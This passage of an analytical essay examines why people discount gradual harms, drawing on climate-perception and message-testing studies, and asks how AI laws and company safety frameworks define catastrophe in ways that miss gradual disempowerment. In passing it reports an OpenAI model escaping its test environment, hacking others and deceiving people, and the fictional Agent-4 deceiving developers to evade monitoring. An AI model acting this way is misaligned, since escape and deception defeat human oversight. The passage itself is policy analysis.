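In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on the website Many Co-Authors that he had taken part in a direct replication of one of the studies, which did not confirm the original results. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. He added that he never had the raw data and that Gino was involved in collecting it. Harvard had earlier asked for four other articles co-written by Gino to be retracted because of concerns about data tampering, according to Bazerman, Minson and colleagues in *About 'Many Co-Authors'*. Gino denies wrongdoing and sued the university, which revoked her tenure in May 2025, according to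 GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025).

The penny-jar result failed to replicate, so it should no longer be used as evidence that people overlook gradual misconduct. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) cannot replace it because that study is about whether people's own small infractions lead them to commit larger ones.

There is better evidence that the way a slow change is shown affects how serious people think it is. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, recruited 799 Americans online and analysed the answers of 766. Everyone read about a fictional town where people skated on the lake in winter. One group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs so that the trend was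 equally strong in both.

On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5, compared with 6.6 for people who saw the temperatures. The difference was fairly modest, at 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). People who saw the lake graph even perceived a larger change in temperature than people who saw the temperatures did. The result held up in a repeat with 440 people. Data from five real lakes produced a slightly larger effect of 0.49 standard deviations among 235 people.

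A further experiment with 392 people suggested a reason. When asked whether the graph showed a point of marked change, 73% of those who saw the lake data said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Both sets of data changed at a constant rate. People who thought they saw such a point also rated the effect of climate change higher.

A statistical model made much the same mistake. It calculated how likely each year was to be the moment of a sudden shift:

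P(shift in year *i*, given the data) ∝ P(data, given a shift in year *i*) × P(shift in year *i*)

The model started with the same probability of a break in every year. It could account for a slow rise in temperature as normal variation between winters. Lake records show only whether the lake froze each winter, so a run of mostly frozen winters followed by a run of mostly unfrozen ones looks more like a break. When the researchers set the model to assume much less temperature variation than there really was, it found clearer breaks in the temperature data too.

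The lake graph is accurate, but using it is a problem because part of its effect comes from people seeing an abrupt change that never happened. Liu and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of graph together where possible.

The results also suggest that people do notice gradual trends. A rating of 6.6 is fairly high, and in another experiment both graphs raised ratings compared with no climate information. But participants saw 80 years of data at once, whereas people ordinarily experience one winter at a time. The experiments also took only about two minutes and did not measure whether anyone acted differently afterwards.

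Survey results differ on how well people notice warming. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in Florida in which many people could not detect temperature rises over five years, and their politics and personal beliefs influenced their sense of risk more than the temperature changes did. In two cities in southern Ghana, by contrast, 79.5% of respondents said that temperatures had been rising over the years, according to *Awareness of Environmental Change, Climate Variability, and Their Role*. Some of them may have learned this from the news. Exceptional years may also have helped them recognise the trend, since 51% of respondents in one city and 37% in the other named 1983 as extremely hot.

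If people have failed to notice a harm, the remedy is to measure it and show them a long record. Yes-or-no measures could be especially useful when they describe something real. For example, a hospital could record each year whether its staff could run it for a week without AI. A change from yes to no would be easier to grasp than a slow rise in an index of automation.

### When people get used to a harm

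People can notice a change and still stop treating it as unusual. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county each week, and compared that week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981 to 1990. Some places and seasons had warmed or cooled more than others, so they could test whether people who had already experienced unusual temperatures commented on them less.

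Unusually cold weather in a cold season produced more posts about the weather at first, but after about five years of similar cold it no longer stood out. Unusual heat in hot, humid weeks became unremarkable even faster, although that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most. Researchers call this a shifting baseline.

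To test whether people had stopped remarking on the weather because they had adapted to it, perhaps by buying air conditioners, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so the weather evidently still bothered people.

Shifting baselines can hide even a very large change if it is steady. The perceived change is then roughly

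perceived change = change per year × average age of the baseline in years

Suppose the average age is four years and the climate warms by 0.05°C a year. After 60 years the climate is 3°C warmer, but each year still seems only 0.2°C warmer than normal. Moore and colleagues found something similar when they applied their more detailed estimates to a high-emissions climate projection for the rest of this century. The US became much hotter relative to a fixed baseline, but relative to the shifting baseline, the average year was only slightly warmer than expected and about a quarter of years were cooler.

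The study covers only average temperatures, and people may find it harder to get used to floods or wildfires. People who stop posting about the heat may still want governments to act on it. The researchers found early evidence that recent unusual temperatures affect belief in climate change, but they say the connection needs more research.

People's idea of what counts as a problem can shift too. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments with between 21 and 91 Harvard students each. In the simplest, students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, the researchers cut the share of dots in the blue half of the range from 50% to 6%. Those students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same overall pattern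 appeared when the researchers warned students beforehand or offered a $10 bonus to the most consistent participants.

The effect also appeared with less trivial judgements. In an experiment with 48 students, about half were shown fewer threatening faces over time, and that half began to see more neutral faces as threatening. In another with 84 students, about half were shown fewer unethical research proposals over time, and that half began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals. The researchers measured these shifts with statistical models of each judgement, which do not give a simple effect size to compare with the lake experiment's.

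Two of the less famous experiments are more relevant to a slow harm. In one, the researchers raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and students became less willing to call a dot blue. People might similarly become less willing to call something harmful as harms become more common. In the other, blue dots became rare gradually for some students and suddenly for others, and the two groups' judgements did not differ significantly. The students' judgements seemed to depend on how common blue dots had become rather than how quickly, which is the opposite of what the frog story would suggest. But the two experiments had only 22 and 37 participants, so the second could easily have been too small to detect a real difference.

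Psychologists have since reproduced the original effect and also reversed it by telling participants after each answer whether it was correct. With this feedback, participants became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue as blue dots became rare. Citizens deciding whether an automated service has gone too far rarely get such clear feedback.

A long record only helps with a shifting baseline if people compare the present with a fixed date. A regulator could list the decisions that a human must still be able to overturn in ten years, and keep reporting on every item, even those that come to seem old-fashioned. Future voters could change the list, but they would know what earlier voters had wanted to keep.

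### When people know about a danger but put it off

A 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 19 countries is good evidence that people fear slow hazards as well as sudden ones. A median of 75% of respondents called climate change a major threat, more than said the same of cyberattacks or infectious diseases, even though the Covid pandemic was still going on. This is consistent with Slovic's account, since climate change could also kill many people and few people feel able to control it.

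Concern about a problem doesn't necessarily make it a priority. When Pew asked Americans in January 2024 what the president and Congress should treat as a top priority, 36% chose dealing with climate change and 63% chose defending against terrorism, although terrorists had killed very few Americans in the preceding years. American opinion on climate change also divides sharply by party, so its slowness is only one possible explanation for its low ranking.

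According to a common theory, people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear pushes out an old one. Darrick Evensen and colleagues tested this in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021) by comparing surveys of the same 1,858 British residents from April 2019 and June 2020, before and during the Covid pandemic. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Later research by Matthew Sisco and colleagues suggested that the pandemic drew attention away from climate change without reducing worry about it. Attention may be more limited than worry, as it was in the study of American disaster relief during the Olympics.

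People who already accept that a danger is serious may need institutions that keep working on it when attention is elsewhere, rather than more evidence. Examples include an agency with a multi-year budget or a law that requires parliament to review the problem on a fixed date. A deadline would also make it harder for officials to postpone a decision.

### A loss with no body count

The simulations by Bodemer and colleagues offer little evidence about gradual disempowerment, because their results depend on deaths and missing births. People who lost their influence over a ministry or a market could live just as long and have just as many children, so the simulations would show no loss.

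The graph experiments are more likely to apply to AI, since the statistical explanation does not depend on lakes or temperature. However, it is hard to find something suitable to plot. Weather stations have recorded temperatures for well over a century, while nobody has a comparable record of how much say people have in the decisions that affect them. Labour's share of income has a long record but is a poor measure of that influence.

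Shifting baselines could be an even greater problem for influence than for weather. In the Twitter study, extreme temperatures kept making people feel worse after they had stopped talking about them, so they still had a reason to want change. People who hand decisions to an AI system may feel better for it, as the favourable ratings from Claude's users suggest. If they enjoy the process, they will have no lasting discomfort to remind them that they have lost influence.

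Rapid change could have the opposite effect. On the rough formula above, with a baseline four years old, a labour share that falls by 0.2 percentage points a year always seems less than one point below normal. If it fell by five points a year, the rate needed to approach zero within about a decade, it would seem 20 points below normal, which people would find very hard to ignore. If AI transforms the economy as quickly as some forecasters expect, people may have too little time to get used to it. They would then be more alert than they have been to climate change, but would have much less time to respond. Nobody has measured how quickly people adjust their sense of how much influence is normal, so the four-year figure is only a guess based on how quickly they get used to changes in the weather.

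A process that is gradual for a country can be sudden for the people in it. A clerk loses a job on a particular day, and a town loses its last human-run bank branch in a particular week. Such events could make a slow loss of influence visible, as the hot year of 1983 may have done for warming in Ghana, but they might not make people think about the longer trend. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* found that, among 1,605 people surveyed about the weather of 2022, each additional record-hot day raised their rating of how bad the daytime heat had been by less than a hundredth of a point on a five-point scale, and had no detectable effect on their belief in climate change. A wave of layoffs might likewise lead voters to demand compensation for laid-off workers without leading them to ask who would make decisions once most people no longer had jobs.

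## What message tests show about public concern over AI

Some critics say that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. If they are right, warnings about an abrupt AI takeover could also distract people from a gradual loss of human influence, which would begin with ordinary changes such as automated work. Researchers have tested the distraction claim directly. They have also compared different ways of presenting AI risk, but no published experiment seems to have varied only the speed of the catastrophe.

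### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks. Others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

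Participants then rated various outcomes that AI might cause. The February study asked only how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up probability and severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They used all three measures in June.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses the researchers tested.

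| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
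| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of existential harm. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms also rose, though only one of those rises is clearly different from zero. The seventh fell by 0.42 points in the May study, as it might if the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. But the June study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one from each category, found no such fall. Half of the May participants were British, so a difference between countries could explain the result, but chance is at least as plausible.

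In June, participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about politics, because participants could rate every harm as serious, while a newspaper or a parliament has to choose what to spend time on. Years of coverage might also have effects that one survey cannot detect. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments also included no questions about a slow loss of human influence, which is much less familiar than bias or misinformation.

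### Attention and concern since 2023

Events in 2023 give only limited support to the claim that warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms. In May, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden's executive order on AI that October still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, more than twice as much in August as it had in 2021, and Google searches for algorithmic bias rose. The clearest sign of distraction came at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, where three of the four discussions about risks were on subjects related to extinction. Nobody knows how much attention these present harms would have received without the warnings.

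Worries about extinction and jobs have both grown since then. The share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Concern about AI has also risen generally (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). In the same Pew Research Center survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. If fear of extinction pushed out fear for jobs, one might expect the share predicting job losses to have fallen. But AI also became much more capable in those years, which could have raised both worries.

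Polls give very different figures for fear of extinction, partly because their questions differ. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans in September 2026 were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When YouGov asked in March about any technology ending the human race, 41% were concerned, about half the share who worried about technology's effect on misinformation. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

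Only 6% of the voters in that survey named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI off their list, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and put AI on it:

share of those expecting extinction who named AI ≈ 2% / 27% ≈ 7%

Among everyone else, the share was about 5%. These figures are rounded, but they suggest that believing AI will probably end humanity made people barely more likely to treat it as a political priority.

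Many people may not distinguish between losing control of AI suddenly and losing it gradually. About eight in ten Americans say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told reporters that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the *Terminator* films. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

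### Which warnings people find most compelling

A survey that forces people to choose between worries can show which ones might move them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

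Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most compelling and the least compelling. This method is called maximum difference scaling. It avoids a common problem with ratings, which is that people call nearly everything important. In its simplest form, the score is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

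Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times would score 0.2. The scores average about zero because every question has people pick one message as most compelling and one as least compelling. Some theme therefore has to come last, even if people find all of them persuasive.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

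Each theme was tested with only three messages, so a single unpopular one could lower its score considerably. Mental health scored roughly zero on two messages, but the third, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, brought its overall score well below that. Better wording might also have raised the score for existential risk, though probably not above that for jobs. The ranking also suggests that something other than suddenness put people off, since an attack with weapons of mass destruction would be sudden too.

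Trippenbach and colleagues campaign on AI risk at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want to mobilise the public to demand regulation. They believe AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. But the result supports the strategy they recommend, which is to begin with everyday harms and then press for laws, such as mandatory safety testing, that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This strategy may be difficult to carry out, because people in their focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to those jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

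Describing a real incident may make extinction warnings more persuasive. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August. Participants used dials to show their reactions to a script about AI risk. The original script quoted warnings from the heads of AI companies, which were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The revised script described an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

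The firm also changed other parts of the script and did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so the incident may not explain the whole difference. In the earlier round, people supported the proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for regulation without convincing people that AI could cause extinction.

The firm also found that the claim that AI is making people dumber did not persuade participants much, because those who used AI did not think it was happening to them. They were more worried about children. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to warn about gradual disempowerment. A claim that AI is dehumanising worked better, perhaps because users could accept it without admitting that they had lost any ability themselves.

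Some people respond to a long argument about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at an hour-long Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Soares was the speaker, the audience had chosen to attend, and the study had no control group. The study shows that interested listeners can change their minds, but it provides little evidence about people who would never go to such a talk.

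### Making a distant risk feel personal

Messages about jobs and children may do well in tests because people can easily imagine the harm in their own lives. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested whether AI could make less familiar risks feel equally personal. Their experiments were about cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, not risks from AI.

Participants first answered questions about their lives. An AI system used the answers to write the opening of a story in which the event affected the participant, then suggested continuations as the participant wrote the rest. In the funding experiment, for example, people spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a specialist, caused by cuts to training grants. Other participants read a ready-made story on the same general topic, or used the system to write about something unrelated,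 such as meeting a celebrity.

The researchers measured how close the risk felt and how strongly people supported policies to address it. The table gives the effect of writing a personal story in standard deviations:

| Topic | Participants | Closeness, compared with ready-made story | Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | Policy support, compared with ready-made story | Policy support, compared with unrelated writing |
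|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 1,007 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite cyberattack | 894 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Personal stories made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but they changed policy attitudes much more for the cyberattack. Speed may not be the reason, even though a cyberattack is sudden and funding cuts do their damage slowly. Science funding is also more politically divisive, which is why Ashkinaze and colleagues expected a smaller effect for it. They also measured attitudes differently, with two questions about funding and seven about satellites.

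Among people who knew little about science funding, writing a personal story raised policy support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading the ready-made one, but the effect was close to zero among people who knew more. Most people are unfamiliar with gradual disempowerment, so a similar exercise might have a fairly large effect on their views, though nobody appears to have tried it.

But making a message personal does not reliably change what people support. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from a person in the future, or an AI-written letter presented as coming from their own future child. Both letters increased parents' empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to an environmental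 charity. The letter from the parent's own child worked no better than the letter from another person.

### How to test speed by itself

None of these studies can show whether people respond more to a sudden catastrophe than to a slow one. Extinction would harm more people than job losses, but it also seems less likely, feels further away and is harder to imagine happening to oneself. When a message about jobs does better than one about extinction, any of these differences could explain the result.

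The closest experiment on AI varied the date of the change. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They told some of them that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave the rest no date. Earlier dates generally did not increase worry about job losses or support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry, perhaps because people found it more believable, as UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) explains. The experiment did not test the speed of the change, since AI could replace most workers within a month in 2060 or over 30 years starting in 2030.

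The experiments with frozen lakes and winter temperatures came closer to isolating the effect of speed, because they made the same trend look either abrupt or smooth. But they were about past weather, and people may think differently about a future loss of control over AI.

Researchers could test the effect of speed directly by giving randomly assigned groups the same account of an AI catastrophe and changing only how long it takes. In every version, AI systems would end up making all the important decisions in business and government, people would be unable to take back control, and nobody would die. The stated chance of this happening would always be 10%.

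Dates make this harder than it sounds. A gradual loss of control that ends on the same day as a sudden one must start earlier, and one that starts on the same day must end later. Three versions would deal with the problem:

| Version | When humans lose control |
|---|---|
| Early and sudden | During one week in January 2035 |
| Gradual | Step by step from January 2035 to January 2045 |
| Late and sudden | During one week in January 2045 |

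If people simply worry more about harms that come sooner, the gradual version should worry them less than one sudden version and more than the other. If suddenness itself alarms them, the gradual version should worry them less than both sudden ones.

The researchers would also have to vary the cause separately, because most stories of an abrupt takeover involve hostile AI and most stories of gradual disempowerment don't. Half the readers of each version could be told that AI systems took control against human wishes, and the other half that people handed it over willingly, which would make six groups. Using several wordings in each group would keep one badly written story from skewing the result.

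Readers might imagine more deaths in a sudden catastrophe even if the text ruled that out. The researchers should ask each person how many deaths they pictured, how likely the event seemed and whether they thought people could reverse it. If the answers differed between versions, the experiment would have changed more than the speed of the catastrophe.

Message tests would need to measure more than worry, because many people who fear extinction from AI do not treat it as a priority. Participants could also rank AI against other political issues and decide whether to donate part of their payment to a group working on AI risk. A second survey a month later would show whether any effect of the message lasted.

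Such an experiment would need a fairly large sample. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d* standard deviations at the 5% significance level,

people needed in each group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

An experiment would need about 700 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.15, which is about the size of the effect that personal stories had on support for science funding. With six groups, it would need about 4,200 people, fewer than the 4,800 who took part in Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment.

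## What kind of catastrophe AI laws and company policies are written for

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models that all define a catastrophe as something that happens in a single incident. The European Union's definition is broader and could cover slow harm to society, but it largely leaves AI companies to decide whether a particular slow harm counts.

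### Fifty casualties in a single incident

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing "catastrophic risk". Under the wording in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions:

- The developer's model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
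- All of this harm would come from one incident.
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use nearly identical wording. New York's act adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a common state-level model is emerging.

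New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to specify harm from a single incident, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the earlier version in December 2025 and the amended one in March 2026. In California, an earlier draft of SB 53 set the casualty figure at 100, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Another Assembly analysis called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The narrow scope was probably one of the concessions needed to pass any law.

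All three laws also exclude lawful federal government activity from what counts as a catastrophic risk. They therefore do little about power concentration, since they would not cover a president who lawfully used AI to gain much more power over citizens.

The main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Once each law takes full effect, these companies must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Illinois will require an annual independent audit from 2028, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says Illinois is the first state to do so. The auditors will check whether a company has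 met its duties under the law, so they will have no particular reason to look for harm that builds up over years.

A critical safety incident usually means somebody has already been hurt. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This fits the abrupt takeover in *AI 2027* well. When OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them, the company might have to report it to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. But the evidence is circumstantial, so its lawyers could argue that the duty does not yet apply. Even after a report, neither law explicitly empowers officials to make the company stop using the model.

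Every year from January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not cover "catastrophic risk", the law's definition of harm. New York's annual reports, which begin in 2028, may recommend any change to the law, so officials there could propose a wider definition of harm.

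### The EU's broader definition

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage for systemic risk, and the harm does not have to come from one event. Under the Act's *Article 3*, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' wide reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage, mentions harm to democratic processes and economic security.

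A gradual loss of human influence could meet this definition, since people would hand over decisions because the most advanced models were so capable. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk fits less well, because many of the harms in her story come from ordinary AI systems, such as surveillance tools and insecure household devices, and so are not specific to the most advanced models.

Companies can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also use other methods, and that the European Commission would begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. The safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists many possible risks for companies to consider, including risks to democratic processes, economic security and public mental health,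 and risks from concentration of power.

The company then considers the characteristics of each risk. The code of practice lists six that support treating a risk as systemic. One is "high velocity", meaning that the harm could happen faster than people could limit it. Gradual disempowerment would often lack this characteristic, but it could have several of the others, because it would grow with the models' capabilities and reach, would be hard to reverse and could set off further harms. A company that took the list seriously would have good grounds to treat gradual disempowerment as a systemic risk.

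The code gives companies less discretion over four risks that it names: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This would not clearly cover a government that had forgotten how to work without AI, because it might still be able to shut down any particular model. Harmful manipulation could be slow, but it requires a model to help distort what people believe or do, and someone who delegates decisions to AI may accurately understand what they are giving up.

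One developer says in its *Safety Security Framework* (2025), which METR hosts on its website, that it reviews a broad range of risks, including risks to economic security and risks from concentration of power. It then concentrates on four key systemic risks, which it selects because they could have cascading effects, have a lopsided impact or be difficult to contain.

The EU's reporting rules are also written for events. A serious incident can be much smaller than in the American laws, since one death is enough, and it can be a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. But it must involve "an incident or malfunctioning". Under the code, a company has between two and 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm, and must give the incident's start and end dates, or its best estimate of them. A company reporting a slow loss of expertise among its customers would have trouble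 giving those dates.

### What AI companies have promised to watch for

Companies wrote safety frameworks before governments required them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the laws resemble them. A company deciding whether to release a model is much more likely to ask what that model could do than what a country will be like after ten years of using AI products from all companies.

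Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy's thresholds concern dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research. It has no threshold for customers becoming unable to manage without Claude, although Anthropic's researchers have studied how Claude can disempower individual users.

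OpenAI came closest to making speed a formal requirement. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set five criteria for the risks it would track most closely, including that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". The harm also had to be severe, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Gradual disempowerment might qualify as irremediable, but the risk also had to be measurable, and nobody has a good measure of human influence. The same version stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category and left it to other company policies. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, so these criteria may change.

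Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to the point of causing severe harm. The threshold could apply to some of the cultural changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it would not apply if a company or ministry handed its decisions to an AI because the AI was honest and usually right.

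### A benefits office that cannot check its AI

Suppose a state benefits office starts using an advanced model to assess claims and draft its rules. The model is cheaper than the staff and makes fewer mistakes. Over eight years the office lays off 90% of its analysts, and 59 other public agencies do much the same. An official still signs every decision, nothing malfunctions, and most claimants are happier than before. But by the end, nobody in the government can tell whether the model's advice is sound, and the office could not pay claims for even a week without it.

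This would trigger no duty under the California, New York or Illinois definitions. Nobody has died, no property has been damaged, and the model has done only what its users asked. Suppose that the advice also had a subtle flaw that cost each agency $20 million a year:

60 agencies × $20 million = $1.2 billion a year

The total would exceed the $1 billion limit, but 60 slow losses are not a single incident, and bad advice is not one of the listed kinds of conduct.

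If the office were in an EU country, the model's developer might have to assess the office's dependence on AI as a systemic risk, although the developer could reasonably conclude that each agency was responsible for its own staffing. Serious-incident reporting would apply only if something went wrong, such as the model causing the office to refuse claims unlawfully.

The AI Act comes closest to addressing this problem in its rules for "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware that they may be inclined to trust them too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people who are competent and trained to do it. An office where no one could still check the system's advice would probably breach that duty. But the duty would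 cover decisions on claims and not the drafting of rules, which may matter more. It also applies to each system separately, so no one would have to consider what happens when 60 agencies lose their analysts at the same time. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

EU data protection law also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that this right can apply to a credit score if a lender relies heavily on it, even if the lender makes the final decision. A claimant could therefore challenge a decision that a model produced and an official merely signed. The claimant might get a better decision, but the court would not order the office to rehire its analysts.

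| Rule or policy | Must harm come from one incident? | Minimum harm | Would the benefits office trigger a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No |
| EU, systemic risk | No | No fixed amount | Possibly, if the developer judges the risk to be systemic |
| EU, serious incidents | Yes, or from a malfunction | One death, or another listed harm | Only if something went wrong |
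| EU, high-risk uses | No | None | Yes for claims, probably not for drafting rules |
| Anthropic's policy | No | Depends on what models can do | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | No, but harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | Probably not |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | No | Severe harm | Not unless the model manipulated officials |

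### OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's threshold

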